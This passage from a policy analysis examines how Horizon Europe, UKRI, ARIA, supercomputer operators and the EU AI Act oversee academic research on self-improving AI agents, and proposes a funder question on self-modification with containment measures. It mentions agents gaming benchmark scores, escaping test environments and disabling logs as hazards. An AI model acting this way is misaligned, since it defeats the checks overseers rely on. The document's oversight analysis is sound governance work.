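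The EU has also funded research on open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring new skills without a fixed end point. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) acknowledges a Horizon Europe grant for PILLAR-robots, a robotics project. The paper is conceptual, and it shows Horizon Europe funding research close to self-improvement rather than a self-improving agent itself.

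| Work | Public money named | What the grant was for | Public statement on ethics or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol coding agent | None in the main text | Not applicable | A safety section on observability and safety tests |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | European Research Council, Royal Academy of Engineering, SPRIND | In the Research Council's case, efficient deep learning | An ethics statement on peer review |
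| Definition of open-ended learning | Horizon Europe | A robotics project | None in the acknowledgement |

The Bristol team declared no public grants but published a fuller discussion of self-improvement hazards than the Cambridge team, which declared three. Two papers can't establish a pattern, and conferences and journals have their own rules on what authors must disclose. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that public money has so far made researchers write more about these hazards.

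The relevant grants are also hard to count. CORDIS and its British counterpart, UKRI's Gateway to Research, are organised by grant, so they work best for finding projects that planned a self-improving agent when they applied. A CORDIS search for such agents would not find REDIAL. Acknowledgements in papers identify some of the missing grants, but they rarely show whether a grant paid for a salary, a computer or the experiment itself. REDIAL's CORDIS entry also contains no ethics self-assessment, so an outsider can't check what the applicant promised.

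### Horizon Europe's call for AI agents

The Commission has now invited such work directly. A topic in the work programme for 2026 to 2027 offered €38 million for "next-generation AI agents", with applications closing on 15 April 2026, according to *Achieving open strategic autonomy in digital and emerging enabling technologies* (2026) from HaDEA, the EU agency that runs the call. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants, gives the full text in *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors*. The Commission lists "advanced self-planning and self-optimization capabilities" as a possible research area and says these should help agents improve their decisions and planning. It also mentions agents that keep learning for as long as they are in use, and names coding as a promising application.

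The Commission doesn't define self-optimisation, so a project would be eligible whether its agent keeps better notes on its past mistakes or rewrites its whole scaffold.

The topic sets few safety requirements of its own. Agents must "be equipped with appropriate validation and monitoring techniques", and the expected outcomes include robustness and reliability. These provisions give scientific evaluators some grounds for assessing robustness, which they no longer do routinely. The Commission also wants benchmarks and regular monitoring, but their purpose is to show progress, and a self-improvement loop that games its score would appear to be making progress. The topic sets no conditions on self-modification, containment or release. The ordinary ethics appraisal applies, as it does to every topic.

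The conditions on who may take part are far more detailed. The Commission limits participation to organisations in the EU and eight other countries, including the UK, and excludes Huawei and ZTE by name. Every partner must declare who owns and controls it, and a partner under foreign control needs a guarantee approved by both the Commission and its own government. As with trusted research in Britain, officials examine who is working on the agent more closely than they examine the agent itself.

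Applicants submitted 83 proposals, of which 64 passed the quality threshold and together requested €1.17 billion. The Commission retained two, put one on a reserve list and set the funding threshold at 15 points, the maximum score. Because ethics experts read only proposals with a chance of funding, they probably saw two or three of the 83. Ideal-ist estimates that the grant agreements will come in mid-December 2026. If so, an ethics panel may still be able to attach requirements to the two retained proposals.

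Each grant is worth about €19 million, so the scaffold project, with its self-improvement loop, would be one task in a large consortium's work plan, perhaps a few lines among industrial trials and data management. Ethics experts who read the whole proposal could find it, but they could just as easily spend their time on the trials, which involve people.

More calls are coming under the Commission's work programme for 2026 to 2027, which schedules a 2027 topic called "Automated Scientific Discovery" and a second one on the same theme for food research. Both belong to RAISE, the EU's pilot scheme for AI in science. A system that automates science doesn't have to improve itself, but machine learning is one of the easier sciences to automate because its experiments run on a computer.

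### ARIA's AI scientists

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder that began work in January 2023 and backs ambitious, risky research. It is separate from UKRI, so UKRI's standard terms and its question on responsible innovation don't apply to ARIA's grants.

ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) offered up to £500,000 for projects of at most nine months in which an AI system forms a hypothesis, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and writes the report. ARIA received 245 applications, its largest response to any call, and doubled the budget to £6 million for 12 projects, according to its *AI Scientist* (2026).

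ARIA selected projects on four criteria: the system's capability and degree of automation, the quality of the research problem, the value of the project for ARIA's own learning, and cost. None concerns ethics or safety. Under the capability criterion, applicants had to show how far the system could automate the workflow "without human intervention". Greater independence from people therefore improved a project's assessment, whereas the Commission's ethics guide treats it as a reason to explain how the system is overseen.

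The application was two pages long, with no annexes, which left little room for a risk assessment. Applicants proposed their own contract terms but had to include a short list of ARIA's, which covers termination, licences, confidentiality and intellectual property, but not safety. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, or ARIA can end it on 30 if the team fails to deliver. ARIA checked the winners before signing, and the final contracts may contain safety terms that the call doesn't list.

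Some of the conditions would still help with a self-improving agent. Each report must state clearly what people did during the research. ARIA's staff meet the teams regularly and visit each site once to verify that the AI system does the work without hidden human help. On that visit they will also see how much the humans supervise it.

Neither test project would have qualified. ARIA required experiments in a physical laboratory and told an applicant with a purely computational project that its system would need to "engage with a lab". It also wanted systems that already worked and offered no money to build one. However, it accepted "some optimisation of the existing system" for the harder of the two problems each team had to propose. An agent that rewrote its own scaffold to solve that problem could therefore have been eligible without anyone describing it as self-improving. ARIA adds that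 the results might lead it to fund the development of AI scientists.

### Work that the conditions miss

Company research is the largest gap in coverage. Weco AI developed AIDE² itself, and the laboratories with the most capable models pay for their own experiments. A company that joins a consortium funded by Horizon Europe accepts the programme's ethics rules, but only for its share of that project. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with researchers at a Canadian university, and neither funder's forms applied to that work.

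When academic work has several funders, it is harder to tell which conditions apply. The Cambridge paper has six funders, and each can set conditions for the work it pays for. A team could assign the sensitive experiment to the grant with the least scrutiny, though it is more likely to use whichever grant has money left. An outsider can't tell from the acknowledgements which conditions applied to the self-improvement loop.

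Even where a grant applies, the ethics check is weaker if it happens years before the research. REDIAL's experts reviewed a project from a 2018 call, and the paper on self-improvement appeared in 2026. Long grants for basic research are meant to leave room for new ideas, and requiring a new ethics review for each one would do more harm than good. But moving from compressing models to building agents that rewrite themselves is a large enough change to affect the risks. Reporting this change depends on the researchers, who may see the new work as the next step in the same efficiency programme.

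Horizon Europe's conditions also don't bind teams that don't get its funding. Of the 83 proposals under the agents topic, 81 were not retained at first, and the ethics experts never saw most of those. The teams still have their ideas, their partners and often a working prototype, and can go ahead on a smaller scale with other money.

Anyone can reuse what a funded team publishes. The Bristol team put its code online, and the Cambridge team plans to release its method as open source. Open release lets other groups check the results and build on them, which is good practice by ordinary scientific standards. It also lets someone with no grant, university or ethics committee start the loop at home with a stronger model. Nic Lane, who leads the Cambridge group, sees a plausible path to much more capable open agents at far lower cost, though he calls the cost result narrow and warns against overstating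 it. If he is right, fewer people will need a funder's money, and so a funder's approval, to do such work.

### Time on public supercomputers

Researchers who train large models need more than a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and many would turn to a public supercomputer. In the EU, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, national governments and industry, allocates time on its machines through calls for proposals. Applicants must belong to an eligible organisation, explain what they will compute and show that their software can use the machine efficiently. Scientific reviewers compare the larger requests, while small requests for testing get a lighter, mainly technical check.

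Britain's equivalent for AI is the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers apply for processor time and must justify both the project and the amount they request. Here too, small requests go through a lighter process than large ones.

These procedures mostly assess whether a project deserves scarce machine time. A reviewer who reads that an agent will design the training runs may well ask about efficiency, since a badly behaved agent could waste the whole allocation. The reviewer would less naturally ask who will test the successor before release, though an access call could include that question.

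Unlike a funder, the operator of a supercomputer can stop a job within minutes, close an account or cut a network connection. Operators also commonly limit how long a job may run and what it can reach on the internet, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If the training team ran its agent on such a machine, these limits might contain the agent better than anything in the grant agreement.

A grant can also bring access to public computing. The Commission expects winners of its agents topic to link to the AI Factories, which give researchers and companies access to EuroHPC machines and expert help. A project that used those machines would be subject to both the ethics appraisal and the operator's controls. The scaffold project would probably avoid the operator's controls, because its model is fixed and the team can buy access to it over the internet, as the Bristol team did.

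### The AI Act's exclusions for research

One might expect the EU's AI Act to cover whatever the funders miss. For research, it mostly does not, because of two exclusions in Article 2:

- *Article 2(6)* excludes AI systems and models, including their output, that people develop and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- *Article 2(8)* excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

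Lawmakers had a good reason for both. Most of the Act regulates products, and researchers would get little done if they had to certify each experimental model as if it were for sale.

Both exclusions probably cover the scaffold project while its loop runs, because the agent exists only for research and nobody outside the team uses it. Publication may end the first exclusion, since a tool that anyone can download for ordinary programming no longer has research as its only purpose. But the Act also largely exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or trigger certain transparency duties. None of these exceptions would normally apply to a published coding scaffold.

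The training project comes closer to the limits because its agent uses the live internet. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Searching the web for training data is not that kind of trial. Even if a regulator disagreed, the Act's detailed rules on real-world testing are for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. So this limit would probably not give anyone a right to examine the training loop.

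The AI Act's exclusion for pre-market research ends when the successor's weights are published, because the model has then reached the market. If the successor is a general-purpose model, its provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts open-source providers from much of the other documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which university projects don't normally approach.

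It is also arguable whether a university that uploads a model's weights to a public site places the model on the market. Under the Act, that requires supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. A university that planned to sell services around the model would have a weaker argument that it had not placed it on the market than one that only published the weights with a paper.

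These duties concern documents that must exist when the model is released, and none begins before training. They wouldn't require an independent test of dangerous abilities for a university's open model. The Act covers a British team only if its system or model reaches the EU market or its output is used in the EU, and Britain has no general AI statute of its own.

### Who can object before the run

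Few people could therefore object to an academic project before it starts. Export officials and the university's ethics committee may have no reason to review either test project, and the supercomputer operator has a say only if the team needs its machine.

The company that supplies the model is a more serious candidate. An agent that uses a commercial service sends every request to the provider, which can forbid certain uses and suspend the account. This may be a faster check than any public body offers. But the provider reacts to what it notices in the requests, has no duty to review the research plan and earns money from each request. It also can't check the work when a team runs an open model on its own machines, the cheaper arrangement that the Cambridge results favour.

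A funder reads a written plan before work begins, has experts available and can refuse the money. Its conditions may therefore be the main outside check, in advance, on academic research on self-improving agents. The strength of that check depends largely on the project's cost. The training project needs expensive computing, so its team has good reason to accept conditions on testing and release. The scaffold team needs so little computing that it could decline a grant with an awkward condition and run the same loop on a departmental budget.

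## Should funders ask directly about autonomy and self-modification?

A funder can set conditions on a self-improvement loop only if somebody there knows that the loop exists. At present, a truthful applicant to Horizon Europe or UKRI can complete the whole form without mentioning it. One remedy would be to ask directly whether an AI system in the project can change itself without a person's approval. The argument for doing so has four premises:

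1. Self-modification creates a hazard that ordinary AI research does not.
2. The present questions do not bring this hazard out.
3. A direct question would.
4. The answer could change the project.

The argument needs all four. If applicants answered candidly and nothing changed as a result, the question would only make the form longer.

### Whether the hazard is distinct

Self-modification is hard to distinguish from normal computing. Engineers have long used programs that try thousands of settings for a model and keep the best, and few people consider these dangerous. Agents that never rewrite themselves can also game a score or leave a test environment, as those in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face apparently did.

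The objection is right about gaming and escape, which come mainly from an agent's freedom to act, but not about drift. A program that searches settings stays within a range that people wrote down, so a reviewer who approves the range has approved everything the program can produce. If an agent can rewrite itself, the reviewer has approved only its starting point.

The premise therefore holds for changes that people have not limited in advance, and any question funders ask should cover only those changes. UKRI already treats an AI system's autonomy as part of a hazard in biology.

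### Whether the present questions bring it out

Defenders of the current forms can point to the catch-all items, such as Horizon Europe's "other ethics issues" and UKRI's question about accidental harm. No form can list every hazard, and an applicant who knows of an unlisted hazard has several places to report it.

This works if applicants know about the hazard and regard it as an ethical matter, but some may not. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, a recommendation from an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI, identifies a lack of ethical awareness among researchers working on AI in EU programmes and warns that the EU could fund damaging projects as a result.

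Even experts may not think of containment when they write about ethics. Iacob and colleagues know self-improving agents better than almost any applicant would, but they left containment out of their ethics statement. This is only one paper, and they were writing for its readers rather than a funder, but the omission suggests that a general question about ethics can miss this hazard.

### Whether a direct question would get a useful answer

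Applicants might simply learn a stock reply to a direct question. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) describes a cautionary case from biology. The US advisory board on biosecurity issued recommendations on dangerous research, and officials copied them into policy documents. The recommendations had no lasting impact on science, partly because of their wording. Scientists had to consider scenarios that were "credible", "plausible" or even "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think such language suits regulators and lawyers better than working biologists.

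Factual questions seem more useful than requests to estimate risk. Researchers asked how plausible a disaster is can paste in a paragraph from their last application, but to list the files an agent can write to, they have to check. An auditor can later compare that list with the archive of versions. Stock answers to factual questions also do less damage, because even a copied sentence such as "the agent cannot edit the scoring program" commits each team to something useful.

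Factual questions also require less judgement from applicants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report a dispute in bioethics over whether scientists can regulate themselves. One side thinks they can if they act in good faith, while the other doubts that they are competent to assess security risks. A computer scientist may well be a poor judge of what a criminal could do with an agent, but should know whether the agent has a network connection.

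Some teams would still look for a way to answer no. If the question exempted loops in which a person approves each change, a student could approve every change without reading it. The exemption would have to require that the person *examine* each change, and even then the funder would be relying partly on the team's honesty.

### Whether the answer could change the project

The weakest premise is that reviewers could make good use of the answers. Under Horizon Europe, the two experts at the screening stage can't write requirements, and they may not be able to tell a strong container from a weak one. *Proposals for adaptation of ethics review processes* (Aliukonis, Gefenas and Lukaševičienė, 2024) lists the problems that reviewers face with new technologies, including a lack of technical knowledge and the limits of reviewing research before it starts. Those limits matter more than usual when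 an agent can rewrite itself after approval.

Asking directly would have some effect even if nobody read the answers, because a team that has to name the person who can stop the run must first find someone willing to do it. Under Horizon Europe, the answers would also bind the team, as the rest of the self-assessment does. UKRI would need to repeat the important promises in a condition of the award to make them binding.

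Funders have changed research before by singling out a type of experiment. After scientists made bird flu spread between mammals, the US government froze federal money for such work. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that the freeze lasted until 2017, when the government published a framework for reviewing proposals. But the laboratories doing that work depended heavily on public money, and the scaffold team does not.

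So the premise holds only if someone with technical knowledge reads the yes answers and has the power to attach conditions. A funder without such a reader should find one before adding a question.

### Whether the funder is the right place for the question

Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that private companies pay for most of the development of large models, so public funders' usual means of influence do not work on the main developers. A sceptic could go further and argue that questioning universities is pointless, because the scaffold project would run one modest loop, whereas the July attack involved hundreds of agents at a company that no research council funds.

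The question is meant to make a public funder aware of what it is paying for. If the aim were to reduce the total risk from self-improving AI, the sceptic would be largely right. But small academic projects can have larger effects once they are published, because others can put a stronger model into the scaffold. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that by 2023 Stanford researchers could already describe a capable language model as cheap and easy to reproduce. They consider this a reason for oversight, since it means more people could misuse such models.

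Another view is that conditions should depend on capability or computing power, whatever the method. EU lawmakers took this approach when they set the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a pause on training models "more powerful than GPT-4". Neither text was about research grants, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a weak agent is harmless however often it rewrites itself, and a very capable one may be dangerous even if it never does.

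Computing power is a poor measure for the scaffold project, which trains nothing and would score zero however capable its agent became. Capability is a better measure, and it may be the only one needed for a project that merely uses a dangerous model. But when an agent is meant to improve, nobody knows at the time of application how capable it will become. A funder could ask about self-modification at the start and require a new review if a later version passes a set level of capability.

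Another objection concerns scientific freedom. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that the German and Austrian constitutions protect freedom of research, and warn that heavy restrictions could obstruct the open publication of models and make compliance hardest for less established teams. This is a good argument against banning release or requiring a long report that only a large university has the staff to write. It is weaker against asking a short question and requesting a release plan, though a plan can turn into a ban if reviewers always prefer the cautious option.

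### What earlier proposals recommended

SHERPA recommended that the Horizon Europe self-assessment require the ethical use of AI in a project's research and development. It also recommended that applicants give evidence of ethical use in the section on societal impact, and that the Commission provide training. The Commission did add AI to the form. It isn't clear how much SHERPA influenced this, but its recommendations and the form both emphasize human rights. The guidelines SHERPA requested, which would specify "who should do what and how it should be done", would fit a self-improvement loop better than the present form does.

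Other projects have focused on the reviewers. TechEthos' *Criteria for ethical review by RECs in emerging technology research* (2023) is addressed to research ethics committees. Aliukonis and colleagues suggest training committee members, adding technical experts, and matching the depth of review to the risk. They also propose digital ethics committees that specialise in AI projects. They discuss AI only in health, with systems such as diagnostic tools in mind. Even so, a university with such a committee could send it the scaffold project.

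Grinbaum and Adomaitis, whose paper TechEthos helped to fund, make the most ambitious proposal, which is to extend the concept of dual-use research of concern from the life sciences to research on language models. They adapt the US biosecurity board's seven categories of dangerous experiment. For example, they replace research that helps a pathogen evade detection with the unpredictable or undetectable behaviour of digital systems. They replace the creation of a new pathogen with models that "invent" capacities and so cause new kinds of harm.

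The board's categories pick out particular experiments that most biologists never perform, but the digital versions describe features of language models in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore conclude that research on such models can count as research of concern. A funder that applied the digital versions literally would have to flag a study of how chatbots translate poetry. None of the seven describes a system that changes itself, although research on self-modification resembles the bird flu work more closely than most AI research does, because researchers in both cases deliberately increase what something can do to study it.

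Their recommendations for testing are more practical. They want standard benchmarks for deliberate abuse, independent human testers who look for unintended harm, and the results published alongside the model. All three would suit the training project.

### Simplification and the next programme

An effort to shorten the forms makes it harder to add any new question. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* lists the changes for 2026 and 2027. The standard limit for a research proposal funded on actual costs is now 40 pages, a summary table on impact is optional, and two tables on costs are gone. The summary mentions no change to the ethics section. But a team short of space in the main proposal may well cut its description of the container, and reviewers could then find one only in the ethics self-assessment.

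The Commission's proposal for the 2028 to 2034 programme, which the Council of the European Union circulated in July 2025, promises "less red tape and reporting, more trust". It would give the programme €175 billion and names the next generation of AI as a possible "moonshot", a large project that several EU funds would support together. Under its ethics article, every project would have to respect the law and ethical principles, but applicants would have to complete an ethics self-assessment only in "award procedures identified in the work programme", so the Commission could exempt whole calls.

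The proposed article also omits the present regulation's requirement to identify "all the foreseeable ethics issues" and its rule that an ethically unacceptable project must be rejected or terminated. It describes no screening by experts. Another article allows extra time for proposals that undergo an ethics assessment, so the Commission evidently expects some form of review to continue and will set the details in its own procedures. Grants signed under the current programme would keep the current rules until they end.

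The Commission could use this flexibility to require self-assessments in every call on AI agents and add a direct question about autonomy and self-modification, without asking Parliament to change the law. It could also decide that software research rarely needs an ethics review, which would weaken the case for the question.

In June 2026 the Council of the European Union left the ethics article essentially unchanged in its version of the text but added an article on research security. Applicants might have to submit a security self-assessment and an initial plan for managing security. The Commission would carry out reviews and checks where appropriate, and could "at any time" reject or terminate a project that broke the security rules. Research on self-improving agents calls for powers like these, but the article mainly guards against the unauthorised transfer of knowledge and technology.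 It might cover an agent that leaves its container only if someone interpreted "security" broadly.

Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal* reports that MEPs questioned the Commissioner about simplification, governance and dual use in October 2025. Christian Ehler, who leads Parliament's work on the regulation, proposed further changes in March 2026, including a "Fast Track to Excellence" for small collaborative projects of up to €2 million and two years, with results within ten weeks of each cut-off date.

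Two or three universities could submit something like the scaffold project to this scheme. A fast decision would suit the research, because the model named in the application would still be fairly new when the work began. But it would leave little time to find an ethics expert who understands agents, unless answers on the form had already shown which few proposals need one. Speed is therefore a reason to ask directly, provided the question is short and most applicants can answer no.

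None of this is settled. According to ERA Portal Austria's *ITRE Committee presents draft reports on FP10 proposal* (2026), Parliament was expected to vote in September or October 2026 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

### A sample question

The following wording is an illustration. Neither funder uses it.

> Will any AI system in the project choose and make changes to its own code, tools, instructions or weights, or train its successor, without a person examining each change before it takes effect? Answer no if the system only searches settings within limits people have set. If yes, attach up to two pages on isolation, stopping rules, limits on self-change, triggers for a new review, and release.

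Ordinary training doesn't count, because people choose the data and the settings. The wording also leaves out an agent's memory, because almost every agent keeps notes and the question would otherwise apply to most of them. This is a compromise, since an agent could change its behaviour a great deal by writing itself new advice. The question would also miss agents that act freely without changing themselves, like those in the July attack. A funder worried about these would need a second question on what an agent can access.

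Both test projects must answer yes. Reasonable teams might supply the following evidence.

| Evidence required | The scaffold project | The training project |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation: what the system can reach, and who has tested this | The model runs inside the container, which has no outside connection; the university's security staff try to break out before the first round | The agent rehearses on stored web pages, then gets live access to approved sites only; it can't create accounts |
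| Stopping rules: what ends the run, and who can end it | The run stops if a version tries to reach the network or disable a log; a named person is on call | The run also stops at a spending limit; the computer's operator can end it too |
| Limits on self-change: what the system may not alter | The scoring program, the logs, the container and the rules for keeping a version | The tests for the successor, the list of approved sites and the spending limit |
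| Triggers for a new review | The team switches to a newer model, or a version passes a set score on security exercises | The successor passes a set score on a dangerous skill, or the team wants it to train a further generation |
| Release plan | The team tests the best scaffold with the strongest model available, then decides whether to publish it | Outside testers report first; the team may keep the weights private without breaking its agreement |

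The scaffold team could write its answers in an afternoon, and a technically competent reader could check them almost as quickly. That reader would probably clear the project, perhaps after asking to see the result of the attempted break-out. The training team has more difficulty with isolation, because its agent will eventually have access to systems that other people own. A list of approved sites reduces the danger, but the agent could still exploit a weakness in one of them. The team's answer on isolation should therefore send the proposal to a full assessment. Both projects would answer yes to the present AI question, so it doesn't help the experts tell them apart.

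A new review would have to be quick. If it took months, teams would set the triggers for review so high that no version of the agent ever reached them. The funder could name a reviewer in advance and promise a reply within, say, ten working days, while the self-improvement loop is paused.

The Commission could test the question in one call for proposals on AI agents before adding it to every form. It should count how many applicants answer yes, how long they spend on the evidence and how often reviewers ask for changes. If reviewers never ask for changes, the Commission should either find better reviewers or drop the question.
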